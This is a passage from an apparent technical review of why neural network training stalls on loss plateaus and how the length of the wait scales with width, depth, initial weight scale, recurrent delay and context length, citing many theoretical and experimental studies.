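With two hidden units, specialisation grows continuously from zero once the load passes 23.7. With three or more, it appears as a jump, and the specialised and unspecialised states are both stable over a range of loads. A network that starts unspecialised can stay that way in this range, even though specialised weights would be better.

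As the network grows, the unspecialised state remains stable over a wider range of loads after the specialised state becomes favoured. For K = 100, the specialised state is favoured from a load of about 69, but the unspecialised state remains stable up to about 1,257. In numbers of examples, the first threshold grows as K and the second as K². Biehl and colleagues regard these transitions as the counterpart of plateaus in one-pass training, since both arise because hidden units are interchangeable, but the theory does not predict how long training takes.

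*Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* (Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, 1999) extended the analysis to any noise level for very large K. Without noise, the favoured state switches to perfect generalisation as soon as there is one example per weight. But an unspecialised state remains stable at any fixed number of examples per weight, so training can still miss the solution even with enough data.

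They also compared the theory with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a fixed training set, using 10 hidden units, 150 inputs and 7,500 examples. At small learning rates, the training and test errors on the plateaus were close to those predicted for the specialised and unspecialised states. With learning rates above about 2, the test error could be well above the prediction. Equilibrium theory can thus predict the height of a plateau in practical training, but not its length.

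In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, Afanah and Rosenow (2025) separated the student's width K from the teacher's width M in this setting. They used ReLU units and replaced the overlaps with three averages, so their theory also covers students with more hidden units than inputs. When the teacher is much narrower than the input dimension d, specialisation starts continuously at a load of about 2π, almost regardless of K/M. Extra student units only lower the plateau, and only until K reaches d. But the load is the number of examples per student weight, so at the same temperature a student with twice as many units needs twice as many examples to reach the transition.

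In Afanah and Rosenow's theory, the transition disappears when M is a sizeable fraction of d. For K = M = d, the error stays at 1/4 − 3/(4π), or about 0.011, however large the load. This is the error that remains when a student has learned only the linear and quadratic parts. Zhou and colleagues' networks do specialise with equal numbers of inputs, student units and teacher units, which seems to contradict the theory, but their ReLU plateau is at exactly this height once we allow for the factor of ½ in Afanah and Rosenow's loss.

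Afanah and Rosenow's approximation could not show the transition to specialisation, because it keeps the overlaps only up to second order and wide ReLU networks specialise through terms of degree 4. It also drops the squared overlaps between student units. For random student vectors with K = M = d, these would add 1/(8π), or about 0.04, to the error, so a real network would have to train before it reached the low plateau. The absence of a transition in the approximation is therefore weak evidence that wide networks avoid the wait.

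### Why wider can be slower or faster

The effect of width depends on which network gets wider and on whether the learning rate changes with it. The following table shows how many examples are needed for the loss to fall to half its plateau value when d = 10,000, relative to a student and teacher with three units each. The numbers come from extending Bocchi and colleagues' formula to that point.

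| Student units | Teacher units | Learning rate | Relative wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | unchanged | 9.5 times |
| 30 | 3 | 10 times higher | 0.95 times |
| 30 | 30 | unchanged | 71 times |
| 30 | 30 | 10 times higher | 7.1 times |

These values are approximate because the formula is accurate only while the overlaps are small. The last row also assumes that the higher learning rate works with 30 teacher units. Still, the same tenfold increase in student width can make training almost ten times slower or slightly faster. A size sweep that always sets K = M mainly measures how task difficulty grows. If the task stays fixed, a larger model may well train faster, as when larger language models learn certain attention patterns sooner.

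Extra student units can help much more when the narrower network is stuck at a local minimum. This happens with ReLU units because, apart from the linear term, their Hermite expansion contains only even degrees. A student unit can therefore reduce the loss by pointing either along a teacher vector or opposite to it. With fixed output weights, a unit that points the wrong way prevents the student from fully matching the teacher.

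*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) shows that such local minima correspond to attracting fixed points of one-pass SGD, so the loss stays flat permanently, at least for small learning rates and large d. *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Huang, 2026) reports gradient flow from 1,000 random starts for a teacher with 20 units. Students with 20 units often remained at one of several high loss levels. More students reached the global minimum when they had 21 units, and still more did when they had 22.

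In related runs with a 17-unit teacher, adding one extra student unit destabilized the minima that had one wrongly pointing unit. Minima with several such units remained but became less common. These experiments measured how many runs succeeded, so they do not establish how escape time depends on K.

The benefit also depends on whether the extra units can shrink. When Huang forced all student vectors to keep the same length, 19-unit students still ended at distinct high loss levels on the 17-unit task after 20 million steps. Even the best runs, which had found all 17 teacher units, kept some error because the two surplus units could not shrink to zero.

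## Small initial weights in deep networks

A deep network can start training on a plateau even when the task has a strong and simple signal, because layers with small initial weights slow the growth of one another's weights. The plateau gets longer with size if a deeper network has more of these layers, or if the initial weights shrink as the network gets wider.

### One mode in a two-layer linear network

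A linear network has no activation function and multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. It can represent no more than a single matrix could, but its training is nonlinear because the weights multiply each other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives exact formulas for how such networks learn.

They started with two layers and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. All the information the network can use is then in the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which links one input direction to one output direction with a strength s. If the two layers start out aligned with these modes, every mode evolves independently. With a₁ as a mode's weight in the first layer and a₂ as its weight in the second, gradient flow gives

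da₁/dt = a₂(s − a₁a₂) and da₂/dt = a₁(s − a₁a₂).

The difference a₁² − a₂² never changes, so two small weights stay nearly equal as they grow. For equal weights, the product u = a₁a₂ obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

and the solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2st)].

While u is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s, as in the escape equation with q = 1. The mode is half learned after time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), so stronger modes are learned first. The table shows three modes, all starting at u₀ = 10⁻⁶.

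| Strength s | Half learned at | Time to rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 24.9 | 8.8 |

The first mode is 90% learned at about t = 8, and the second reaches 10% at about t = 11. The loss is nearly flat in between, and again from about t = 15 to t = 20. A smaller u₀ delays each mode's rise without slowing it, so the plateaus lengthen while the drops between them take the same time.

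The formula assumes aligned layers, but Saxe and colleagues found that it also roughly described linear networks trained from small random weights. A network with tanh units behaved similarly on the same task, although they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

### From one effective unit to the next

Each plateau in this example lies near a saddle at which the network has learned only some of the modes. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied the limit where the initial weights approach zero. They proved that gradient flow leaves the saddle at zero along a path on which the network acts as if every hidden layer had one unit. That path leads to a second saddle, where every weight matrix has rank 1. The proof covers almost every random start for networks of up to three layers, and at least half of them for deeper networks.

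They conjecture that training then continues through saddles of rank 2, 3 and so on until it reaches a solution. This is hard to prove because the flow might approach the second saddle from an unlucky direction and fail to leave it as expected. In a simulation, a four-layer network of width 100 learned a 10×10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries. The loss had three plateaus, which matched the saddles of rank 0, 1 and 2.

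Zhang and colleagues describe the same progression in other architectures by counting effective units. For example, two ReLU units with proportional weights keep them proportional under gradient flow, so they act as one unit. Training from small weights can therefore follow a path on which a wide network behaves like a narrow one. At each escape, the network gains one or a few effective units: a higher rank in a linear network, another kink in a ReLU network, another kernel in a convolutional network or another head in an attention model.

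In two-layer networks, escape from the plateau was found to happen in two ways. In linear networks, all hidden units grow fastest along the strongest mode. If the two strongest modes have strengths 1 and 0.5 and the weights start at 10⁻⁴, the weights along the second mode are only 0.01 when those along the first reach 1.

In linear self-attention (attention without the usual softmax function), the head with the largest initial weights grows fastest. The simplest equation with this behavior is dv/dt = v². If two heads start at v = 0.010 and v = 0.009, the second has reached only about 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

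Because of this difference, adding heads to the attention model shortened its plateaus, while widening the linear network hardly changed its loss curve. More heads give more random starts, so the largest initial weights lie closer together. When all modes had equal strength, the linear network kept only its first plateau, while the attention model still had several.

Tanh networks are an exception. Their units also align with one direction at first, but tanh units with proportional weights don't act as a single unit, so training isn't guided towards the one-unit saddle. For deep networks, Zhang and colleagues present simulations and a conjecture about which kind of escape to expect. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) also cites experiments in which deep ReLU networks went through several plateaus in both supervised and self-supervised training.

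### The number of small layers sets the exponent

In Rawal and DeWeese's law for deep networks with smooth activation functions, the first b layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary scale. In a chain of single weights, each small weight w then grows as

dw/dt = κΓ·w^(b−1),

where κ is the product of the weights that start at ordinary scale and Γ is the strength of the input-output correlation. This is the escape equation with q = b − 1. The table gives the wait as a multiple of 1/Γ, leaving out constants.

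| Small layers b | Wait | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | ln(1/ε) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/ε | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |

Total depth affects only the constant factor in the plateau's length. The plateau is logarithmic in 1/ε for a 20-layer network in which two layers have small initial weights, but of order 1/ε² for a four-layer network in which all the layers do. Layers at ordinary scale do not add to the exponent because they pass the signal on at full strength and their weights barely change before the escape.

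The proof for full networks relies on the small layers growing together. In a linear network, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers stays constant, as a₁² − a₂² does in the two-layer model. With a smooth activation function g, this difference changes by an amount that depends on z·g′(z) − g(z), where z is a unit's input. For tanh and small z, this expression is about −⅔z³. At z = 0.1 its magnitude is less than 1% of z, so the layers stay nearly balanced until the network escapes the plateau.

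To test the law, Rawal and DeWeese trained networks with one to six small layers. For each b, they fitted the constant at the smallest ε, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at the other values of ε. It also worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, including with targets based on the real class labels, and its predictions remained accurate under stochastic gradient descent.

The correlation Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the label times the input. It can be computed from the training set before training. When the target combines several features, their contributions add as vectors and can partly cancel. For example, if two equal contributions are 150° apart rather than 90°, Γ is 2.7 times smaller, so the plateau is 2.7 times as long. In a comparison of possible measures of signal strength, predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8% on average, while adding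 up the sizes of the contributions and ignoring their directions gave an error of 49%.

The law requires Γ > 0. If Γ is zero, as for z³ − 3z or a sparse parity, any escape depends on weaker, higher-order signals and has a different timescale.

The theory also covers only the first escape, in networks with a single output. With one output, E[yx] is a single vector, so the linear parts of all the target's features start to grow together. Saxe and colleagues' sequence of modes requires several outputs. A single-output network may hit later plateaus while it learns the nonlinear parts of the target, but the law gives no times for them. The law does not cover ReLU, because ReLU isn't smooth at zero.

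### Adding layers without lengthening the wait

Whether a deeper network has a longer plateau depends on whether each initial weight or the product of the weights stays fixed as layers are added. With Γ = 1, and ignoring the slowdown near the solution, a chain of three weights that start at 0.1, with a product of 0.001, takes a time of 9 for the weights to reach 1. A chain of ten weights that start at 0.1 takes 12.5 million. If the ten weights start at about 0.5, which keeps their product at 0.001, the time is only 31.

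Saxe and colleagues analysed the case where the product stays fixed. The best learning rate falls in inverse proportion to depth, and at that rate the number of steps levels off as the network deepens. They confirmed this by training linear networks with up to 100 layers on MNIST.

Training time still grew with depth in experiments that used Gaussian weights scaled so that each layer preserves the length of a typical signal. Multiplying many such matrices together shrinks signals almost to zero in most directions and greatly stretches them in a few. The network therefore starts with very weak connections in most directions, even though no single layer has unusually small weights. Random orthogonal matrices preserve a signal's length in every direction, and training time did not depend on depth when they were used as the initial weights.

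### Weight decay can turn the saddle into a barrier

These results assume that nothing pushes the weights back towards zero. Weight decay does exactly that. If it shrinks each weight at rate λ, the growth equation for b small layers, with κ = 1, becomes

dw/dt = Γ·w^(b−1) − λw.

With b = 2, the weights grow whenever Γ is larger than λ, but with b ≥ 3 they grow only if w^(b−2) is above λ/Γ. Four layers whose weights start at 0.1 would therefore never escape the plateau if λ were more than 1% of Γ.

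Ziyin and Ueda (2022) showed in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* that in linear networks with weight decay and more than one hidden layer, the point where all weights are zero is always a local minimum, so training from very small weights needs noise to escape it. In their noisy simulations of these networks, the loss rose slowly before falling steeply, whereas with a single hidden layer it fell from the start. A slow rise in the total loss, including the weight-decay term, therefore suggests that the network is crossing a barrier.

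### When the initial scale depends on width

In Rawal and DeWeese's law, width affects only the constant as long as ε is fixed. But initialisation schemes usually make the weights smaller as a layer gets wider. Jacot and colleagues drew the weights of linear networks of width K with variance K^(−γ) and found that the effect of width depends on γ:

| Exponent γ | Starting point in a wide network | Plateaus as K grows |
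|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Close to a global minimum | Disappear |
| 1 | About equally far from a global minimum and a saddle | Keep roughly the same length |
| Above 1 | Close to the saddle at zero | Lengthen |

They observed all three patterns in four-layer networks of widths 10, 100 and 1,000.

The escape law gives a rough estimate of how fast the plateau lengthens with width when γ is above 1. A layer of width K multiplies the length of a typical signal by about K^((1−γ)/2), which corresponds to ε in the law. With γ = 2, this factor is 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000. The plateau in a four-layer network lasts on the order of 1/ε², so with γ = 2 its duration grows in proportion to the width. This estimate leaves out constants, and Jacot and colleagues did not fit an exponent to their curves.

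Wide networks with γ below 1 train in the lazy regime. The output depends on so many sizeable weights that a tiny change in each is enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like a model with fixed features, and training changes only how it combines them. If the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is with enough data, it falls exponentially from the start, without the plateaus that small weights cause.

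Raising the initial weight scale to get rid of a plateau can also change what the network learns. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to recover a 30×30 matrix of rank 1 from 20% of its entries. Networks in the lazy regime fitted those entries with matrices of almost full rank, and on the rest they did no better than predicting zero everywhere. Networks that started near the saddle found low-rank solutions, and their test error approached zero.

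A fast, exponential drop in the loss doesn't prove that a network is lazy. Zhang and colleagues initialized linear networks with large, low-rank weights. When the rank was lower than the task required, the loss fell quickly at first and then went through plateaus. When the rank was exactly what the task required, the loss fell exponentially with no plateau, even though the network still learned a low-rank solution.

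### Neural quadratic forms

Many of these models resemble each other because they share the same leading term when the weights are small. Ziyin and colleagues derived this term for any layer made of interchangeable units. Let w_i contain all the weights that belong to unit i, both incoming and outgoing. Near zero, the layer's output is

f(x) ≈ f₀ + Σ w_iᵀ·A(x)·w_i.

They call this a neural quadratic form. The structure matrix A(x) contains everything specific to the architecture. In a two-layer network with activation function g, a unit with input weights J and output weight v contributes about g′(0)·v·(J·x), so A(x) pairs v with J through the input x. In a convolutional layer with sum-pooling, the sum of the image patches replaces x.

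When ordinary attention is expanded in small weights, the quadratic term uses only the average of all tokens. The query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, do not appear until fourth order, so a head with very small weights initially does little more than average the tokens. Linear self-attention has no quadratic term because each head multiplies three sets of weights, so its plateaus need a different expansion.

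Training depends on the units only through the matrix M = Σ w_i·w_iᵀ, whose size does not change with width. In the simplest case, its eigenvalues z_k each follow their own equation,

dz_k/dt = z_k(r_k − C_k·z_k),

which gives the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a linear network. More generally, the features also affect one another's growth, as species do in the Lotka–Volterra equations of ecology.

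The equation also shows how separate steps merge into a smooth curve. If feature k grows at rate r_k = 1/k and every feature starts at 10⁻⁶ of its final size, successive features reach half their final size 13.8 time units apart, but feature k takes 4.4k units to rise from 10% to 90%. From the third feature on, each rise is still under way when the next begins. Starting from 10⁻⁶⁰ would keep the steps separate only until about the thirty-first feature.

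If the rates fall as k^(−α) and the features' contributions to the loss as k^(−β), about t^(1/α) features have switched on by time t. The features still missing contribute a loss of about

t^(−(β−1)/α).

With α = 1 and β = 2, for instance, doubling the training time halves the remaining loss. This law relates loss to training time and does not predict how the final loss depends on model or dataset size.

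Ziyin and colleagues compared small perceptrons, convolutional layers and attention layers with their quadratic forms under three optimisers. Each model matched its quadratic form almost exactly at an initial weight scale of 0.01 but visibly diverged from it at 0.2. The predicted power law appeared in a network whose inputs and target they had built to have power-law spectra, but not in an ordinary tanh network trained on the raw input. The experiments therefore show that merging steps can produce a power law, but not that ordinary loss curves arise this way.

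The theory has several other limits:

- The layer must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and the basic derivation also leaves out bias terms and normalisation layers.
- The solutions with separate S-shaped curves require special data, for example structure matrices that share the same eigenvectors and features that are uncorrelated.
- The power-law spectra are an assumption, and the theory does not explain where they would come from.
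- Some plateaus in the experiments did not appear in the quadratic model. Ziyin and colleagues attribute them to cubic and higher terms.

The quadratic term corresponds to b = 2 in Rawal and DeWeese's law. With three or more stacked layers of small initial weights, the lowest-order term is higher than quadratic.

### Depth after the escape

A network that escapes the plateau later than another can still finish training sooner. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, studied linear networks with N layers and one output, on data whose variances fall off as a power law. If all layers start at a small scale s, the first escape takes a time of order ln(1/s) for two layers and s^(−(N−2)) for three or more, in line with the escape law. Watanabe et al. then examined how fast the loss falls after this escape.

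Suppose that a single layer, which is ordinary linear regression, lowers the loss as t^(−a). Tasks with a below 1 are difficult because much of the target lies along input directions with little variance. As the network learns more of these directions, its weights keep growing. In a deep network, each layer's growth enlarges the gradients of the others, so learning speeds up. Their equations imply that, for a < 1, the loss falls after the escape as

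t^(−aN/(1 + a(N−1))).

For a = 0.5, the exponent is 0.67 with two layers and 0.8 with four. On easier tasks, with a above 1, the weights stop growing and the exponent does not depend on depth. An earlier analysis had predicted that depth would never change the exponent.

The table combines the two effects for a = 0.5 and s = 0.1, with all constants set to 1.

| Layers | Escape | Total time to 10% of the loss at escape | Total time to 1% |
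|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 34 | 1,002 |
| 4 | 100 | 118 | 416 |

The four-layer network takes longer to reach 10% but reaches 1% more than twice as fast. The actual crossover depends on the constants, and the power law holds only until the network starts to learn the directions with the least variance. Watanabe and colleagues found a qualitatively similar effect of depth in ReLU networks and on a regression task based on image data.

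## Recurrent networks that must remember across a long delay

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a hidden state, which is its only record of earlier items. It applies the same weights at every step, so after 100 steps the first input has passed through 100 copies of one layer. The signal can almost disappear, as in a deep network with small weights. The system size here is the delay T between a cue and the response that depends on it.

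### Delay tasks and their loss curves

In the adding problem, the network receives a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and two of the numbers are marked, one in each half of the sequence. After the last step, the network must output the sum of the two marked numbers. A network that ignores its input does best by always outputting 1, which gives a mean squared error of 1/6, or about 0.167. The loss stays near that level until the network starts to use the markers.

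In the copying task, the network reads ten symbols from an alphabet of eight, waits through L blanks and then reproduces the symbols. For a network that outputs the blanks correctly but guesses the symbols, *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives a loss of 10·ln 8/(L + 20). This is 0.173 for L = 100 but only 0.020 for L = 1,000, because the loss is averaged over all steps, including the easy blank ones. The plateau gets lower as the delay grows, so a fixed loss threshold would misplace the end of the plateau.

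Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026), in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, measured how long LSTMs and GRUs took to train at several delays. Both are common designs whose gates control how much of its old state each unit keeps. With standard initial gate settings, all five LSTM runs solved the adding problem within 5,000 updates when the sequences had 100 steps. With 200 steps, all five needed more than 5,000 updates but succeeded within 20,000, with a median of 8,100.

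On a recall task, the LSTM had to name the symbol it saw at the first step. At length 30, it needed 1,700 updates on average. At length 45, only three of five runs succeeded within 20,000 updates, and none before 5,000. These counts include all updates until the network reached a set accuracy, so they cover some training before and after the plateau.

### Vanishing gradients

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) gave the older explanation in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*. They showed that gradient-based training gets harder as the delay grows, and described a trade-off between learning efficiently and holding information for a long time.

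A network with one linear unit shows the problem. Let the input weight be b, the recurrent weight w and the output weight v. After T steps, a cue x contributes

v·w^T·b·x

to the output. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, larger linear networks split into independent pieces of this form. The gradient for b contains the factor w^T, which shrinks exponentially with the delay if w is below 1.

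To see the effect on training time, set b = v = 1, let the cue be +1 or −1 with no further input, and train only w to reproduce the cue. The loss is ½(1 − w^T)², and gradient flow gives

dw/dt = T·w^(T−1)·(1 − w^T).

While w^T is small, this is the escape equation with c = T and q = T − 1. The table shows the time w takes to grow from 0.9 to 1, ignoring the slowdown near the solution.

| Delay T | Gradient factor 0.9^T | Training time |
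|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 0.0000000007 | 29,000 |

This factor depends strongly on the starting weight. At w = 0.99, the factor for T = 200 is still 0.13. At w = 1.1, it is above 13,000 after 100 steps, and the gradient explodes instead of vanishing. For networks with many units, *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) proves that gradients vanish if the largest absolute eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix is below 1/γ, where γ is the steepest slope of the activation function.

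Gates slow this decay only if they are initialized to keep nearly all of the old state. After 100 updates on Kholodniak and Prokhorov's recall task at length 45, the GRU's final state was about ten orders of magnitude less sensitive to the first input than to the last. For the LSTM, the gap was about three orders of magnitude.

They also tested chrono initialisation, an existing method that sets the gates to give units different initial memory times, up to roughly the length of the task. A unit with memory time u keeps a fraction u/(1 + u) of its state at each step, so with u = T about 37% is left after T steps. All 360 runs with this initialisation succeeded within 5,000 updates, compared with 120 of 360 with standard settings. The LSTM needed 240 updates for recall at length 30 and 820 at length 250, so training time still grew with the delay, but less than proportionally.

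This is good evidence that the initial memory times cause much of the wait. It does not isolate the effect of the gradient, because the same gate settings also determine how long the state lasts. The signal's rate of decay is also a poor predictor of which designs will learn the task. After 100 updates on the adding problem with 200 and 400 steps, sensitivity to past inputs fell by about 23% per time step in the GRU and 12% in the LSTM. Yet the GRU solved both lengths within 5,000 updates and the LSTM solved neither.

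Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how many training sequences are needed to distinguish the gradient signal at a given lag from noise. If the signal's strength at lag ℓ is f(ℓ), the number needed scales as f(ℓ)^(−κ), where κ is 2 for Gaussian noise and larger for noise with frequent extreme values. In trained networks with a constant gate, f fell exponentially, by about 5% per step. In GRUs, it fell roughly as ℓ^(−0.95) over lags from 4 to 768. With κ = 2, increasing the lag from 100 to 200 would require about 22,000 times as many sequences in the constant-gate networks and 3.7 times as many in the GRUs.

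*Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) similarly concludes that the number stays polynomial in the lag if the network keeps a broad spread of memory times. Being able to detect the signal is necessary but not sufficient for learning, so these results do not give the length of a plateau.

Training can also be hard when gradients do not vanish. Zucchet and Orvieto's *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) attributes this to the output becoming more sensitive to small changes in the weights as the memory gets longer. In the one-unit example, the curvature of the loss at the solution w = 1 is T². Gradient descent is stable there only if the learning rate is below 2/T², so doubling the delay reduces this limit to a quarter of its value.

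### Slow activity near a ghost point

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, gave a different account of why learning is abrupt. It involves two dynamical systems that are easy to confuse: the network's activity, which changes during a trial while the weights stay fixed, and training, which changes the weights from one update to the next.

Suppose that a single number x describes the activity, and that it follows

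dx/dt = a + x².

The weights determine a. If a is negative, there are two fixed points, at x = −√(−a) and x = √(−a), and activity that starts between them settles at the lower one. As a rises to zero, the two points merge and disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. For small positive a there is no fixed point, but x still moves very slowly near zero. Dinc and colleagues call this leftover bottleneck a ghost.

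The time to pass from x = 0 to very large values is

∫ dx/(a + x²) = π/(2√a).

The state spends half of the passage time moving from 0 to √a. Reducing a by a factor of 100 makes the passage ten times as long, so a network can use the ghost as a timer.

In the delayed-activation task, the output has to be 0 until time T and 1 from then until 2T. If the output switches when x escapes, the best value is a* = π²/(4T²), or about 0.00025 for T = 100. For a above a*, the output switches too early, and the loss is

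T − π/(2√a).

Its slope is π/(4a^(3/2)), which is 32 times smaller at 10a* than just above a*. Training is slow while a is large because the passage is then so short that small changes in a hardly affect it. The plateau can occur without a saddle point of the loss.

Integrating the slope gives the number of updates needed to bring a from a₀ down to a* at learning rate η:

(8/(5πη))·(a₀^(5/2) − a*^(5/2)).

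For T = 100, a₀ = 10a* and η = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives a wait of about 1,535 updates. In the simulation by Dinc and colleagues with these values, the loss dropped at around update 1,500. The value of a stayed positive throughout, so no bifurcation caused the drop. According to the formula, the loss falls only from 0.68T to 0.64T over the first half of the wait, but from 0.50T to zero over the last tenth.

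### Ghosts in trained networks

Dinc and colleagues first looked for ghosts in actual recurrent networks by training networks of 100 units whose recurrent matrix had rank one, which reduces their activity to a single variable. The loss fell abruptly as a ghost formed, and the number of fixed points did not change.

A rank-two network had to report, after a delay, which of two cues it had received. Its loss dropped twice in the first 8,000 epochs. At the first drop, a bifurcation created two stable states, one for each cue, but the network responded too early. At the second, a ghost formed for each cue and delayed the response, so only the second drop fits the ghost account. Networks with unrestricted recurrent matrices also formed ghosts, but combined them with other ways of delaying the output.

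These experiments show abrupt learning and the accompanying change in activity, but they do not measure how the plateau's length grows with the delay.

### How the delay limits the learning rate

The ghost model does predict how the highest usable learning rate depends on the delay. If an update pushes a below a*/4, the output stays at 0 for the whole trial. The loss is then T whatever the exact value of a, so the gradient is zero and training stops for good. Dinc and colleagues call this a no-learning zone. Close to a*, the slope is 2T³/π², and an update can jump into the zone if the learning rate exceeds

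η* = (3π⁴/32)·T⁻⁵.

For T = 100 this is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and simulations failed at about that value. Averaging the loss over time, which divides it by T, changes the scaling to T⁻⁴.

The length of the plateau depends on the starting point a₀. If a₀ is always 10a*, training at the limit η* takes about 170 updates for any delay. If a₀ stays fixed while the delay T grows, the number of updates grows roughly as T⁵, so doubling the delay multiplies it by about 32. Dividing the loss by T doesn't change either result, because it slows training and raises the limit by the same factor. A fixed a₀ is the more natural assumption because random initial weights don't depend on the task's delay, but Dinc and colleagues did not test the T⁵ growth.

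Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, tested the learning-rate limit by training more than 35,000 networks. They found that networks can also time a response with a limit cycle, in which the activity moves around a closed loop. The table compares the learning-rate limits predicted for a loss averaged over time with the measured limits.

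| Case | Highest learning rate | Reduction when T doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost, theory | T⁻⁴ to T⁻⁵ | 16 to 32 times |
| Limit cycle, theory | T⁻² to T⁻³ | 4 to 8 times |
| Cue task, measured | T^(−2.40) | 5.3 times |
| Cue task with a return to zero after the response, measured | T^(−1.57) | 3.0 times |

In the simple models with equal delay and response times, limit cycles tolerate a higher learning rate than ghosts once T exceeds about 15 times a neuron's time constant. Longer delays also favoured limit cycles in the experiments, and networks that had to return to zero after responding almost always learned them. Ghosts may therefore matter least at the longest delays.

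In a control task without a delay, the learning-rate limit depended only mildly on the length of the response, so the delay itself is the likely cause of the scaling. The measured exponents are weaker evidence for a particular mechanism, since even the one-unit linear network has a limit that falls as T⁻². If the number of updates is inversely proportional to the learning rate, the first measured exponent implies that the wait grows at least fivefold each time the delay doubles. However, Kurtkaya and colleagues measured only which delays were learnable, not plateau lengths.

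### Remedies

Chrono initialisation is the best-tested remedy here for vanishing gradients, and it does not require knowing the exact delay. When Kholodniak and Prokhorov set the assumed delay about four times too short or too long, 119 of 120 runs without dropout or similar noise still succeeded within 5,000 updates.

Another approach is to let units skip updates and keep their state unchanged. In *Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling* (2026), a GRU of this kind reached 85% accuracy on the copying task with a delay of 2,000 steps, compared with 28% for an ordinary GRU. When random noise replaced the blanks that fill the delay at test time, accuracy fell to 49% for the selective GRU and about 10% for the ordinary one, so both networks had learned to depend partly on the blanks.

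One remedy based on the ghost account is to remove the restriction on the recurrent matrix's rank, even though rank one is enough for the delayed-activation task. In experiments by Dinc and colleagues, this raised the highest usable learning rate by nearly two orders of magnitude, and the loss dropped sooner by up to the same factor. Part of the gain may come from differences in the initial weights.

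A network already in a no-learning zone needs a different remedy. Dinc and colleagues trained 100 rank-one networks at a high learning rate for 6,000 epochs, and 48 ended in such a zone. Replacing the output's sharp switch between 0 and 1 with a more gradual one restored a small gradient and allowed these networks to learn again, but making the switch too gradual also prevented learning. Momentum and adaptive learning rates are unreliable remedies because they can enlarge the steps just as a approaches a*.

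### A long memory without a long wait

Longer memory does not always mean a longer plateau. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, trained linear networks to keep a running total of random inputs in which older inputs fade at a rate c*. The memory time is 1/c*. With initial weights of scale σ, the first escape takes a time of about

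½(1 + c*)·ln(1 + 4(1 + c*)/σ).

For σ = 0.01, lengthening the memory from 5 to 50 time units shortens this wait from 3.7 to 3.1. In a simplified model that trains only the network's memory time, the total training time stays finite even as the target memory becomes infinite.

The running total differs from a cue task because it depends most on the newest inputs. The network can learn from those first and then extend its memory gradually, whereas a silent delay has no such intermediate steps. The result also depends on how the loss is scaled. The initial loss in this task is 1/(2c*), so it grows with the memory time and strengthens the gradient. Dividing the loss by its initial value would make the simplified model's training time grow in proportion to the memory time.

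## Transformers that must find a few relevant tokens in a long context

A transformer has direct access to every earlier token, so it does not have to carry a cue through a long delay as a recurrent network does, but it does have to learn which tokens matter. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It scores every token in the context by the inner product of that token's key with the current token's query. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and rescales them into weights that add up to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the values.

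At the start of training, the attention scores are nearly equal, so each of the T tokens in the context has an attention weight of about 1/T. In a context of 1,000 tokens, the one token that determines the answer contributes about 0.1% of the head's output. The gradients for that token's score and value contain the same factor of about 1/T, so the network is slow to learn both where the token is and what to do with it.

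### How the wait grows with context length

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a minimal model of this problem. The input is T random vectors with d components each, and the target is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix W\*. The model takes a softmax-weighted average of the vectors and multiplies it by its own matrix W. Training adjusts W and one attention score per position, starting from W = 0 and equal scores.

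Two numbers then describe gradient flow. One is w, the component of W along W\*, which has to grow from 0 to √d. The other is a, the amount by which the last token's score exceeds the others. For large d and T, and while the last token's weight α is still small,

dw/dt = α/√d and da/dt = α·w/√d, where α ≈ e^a/T.

The score a can't grow until w has moved away from zero. After that, a and w speed up each other's growth, much as the two layers of a linear network do.

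Linearising these equations around the starting point gives the escape equation with q = 1 and c = 1/(√d·T), and a wait of order √d·T·ln(√d·T). The logarithm disappears if we keep the exponential e^a. Dividing one equation by the other gives a = w²/2, and integrating then gives

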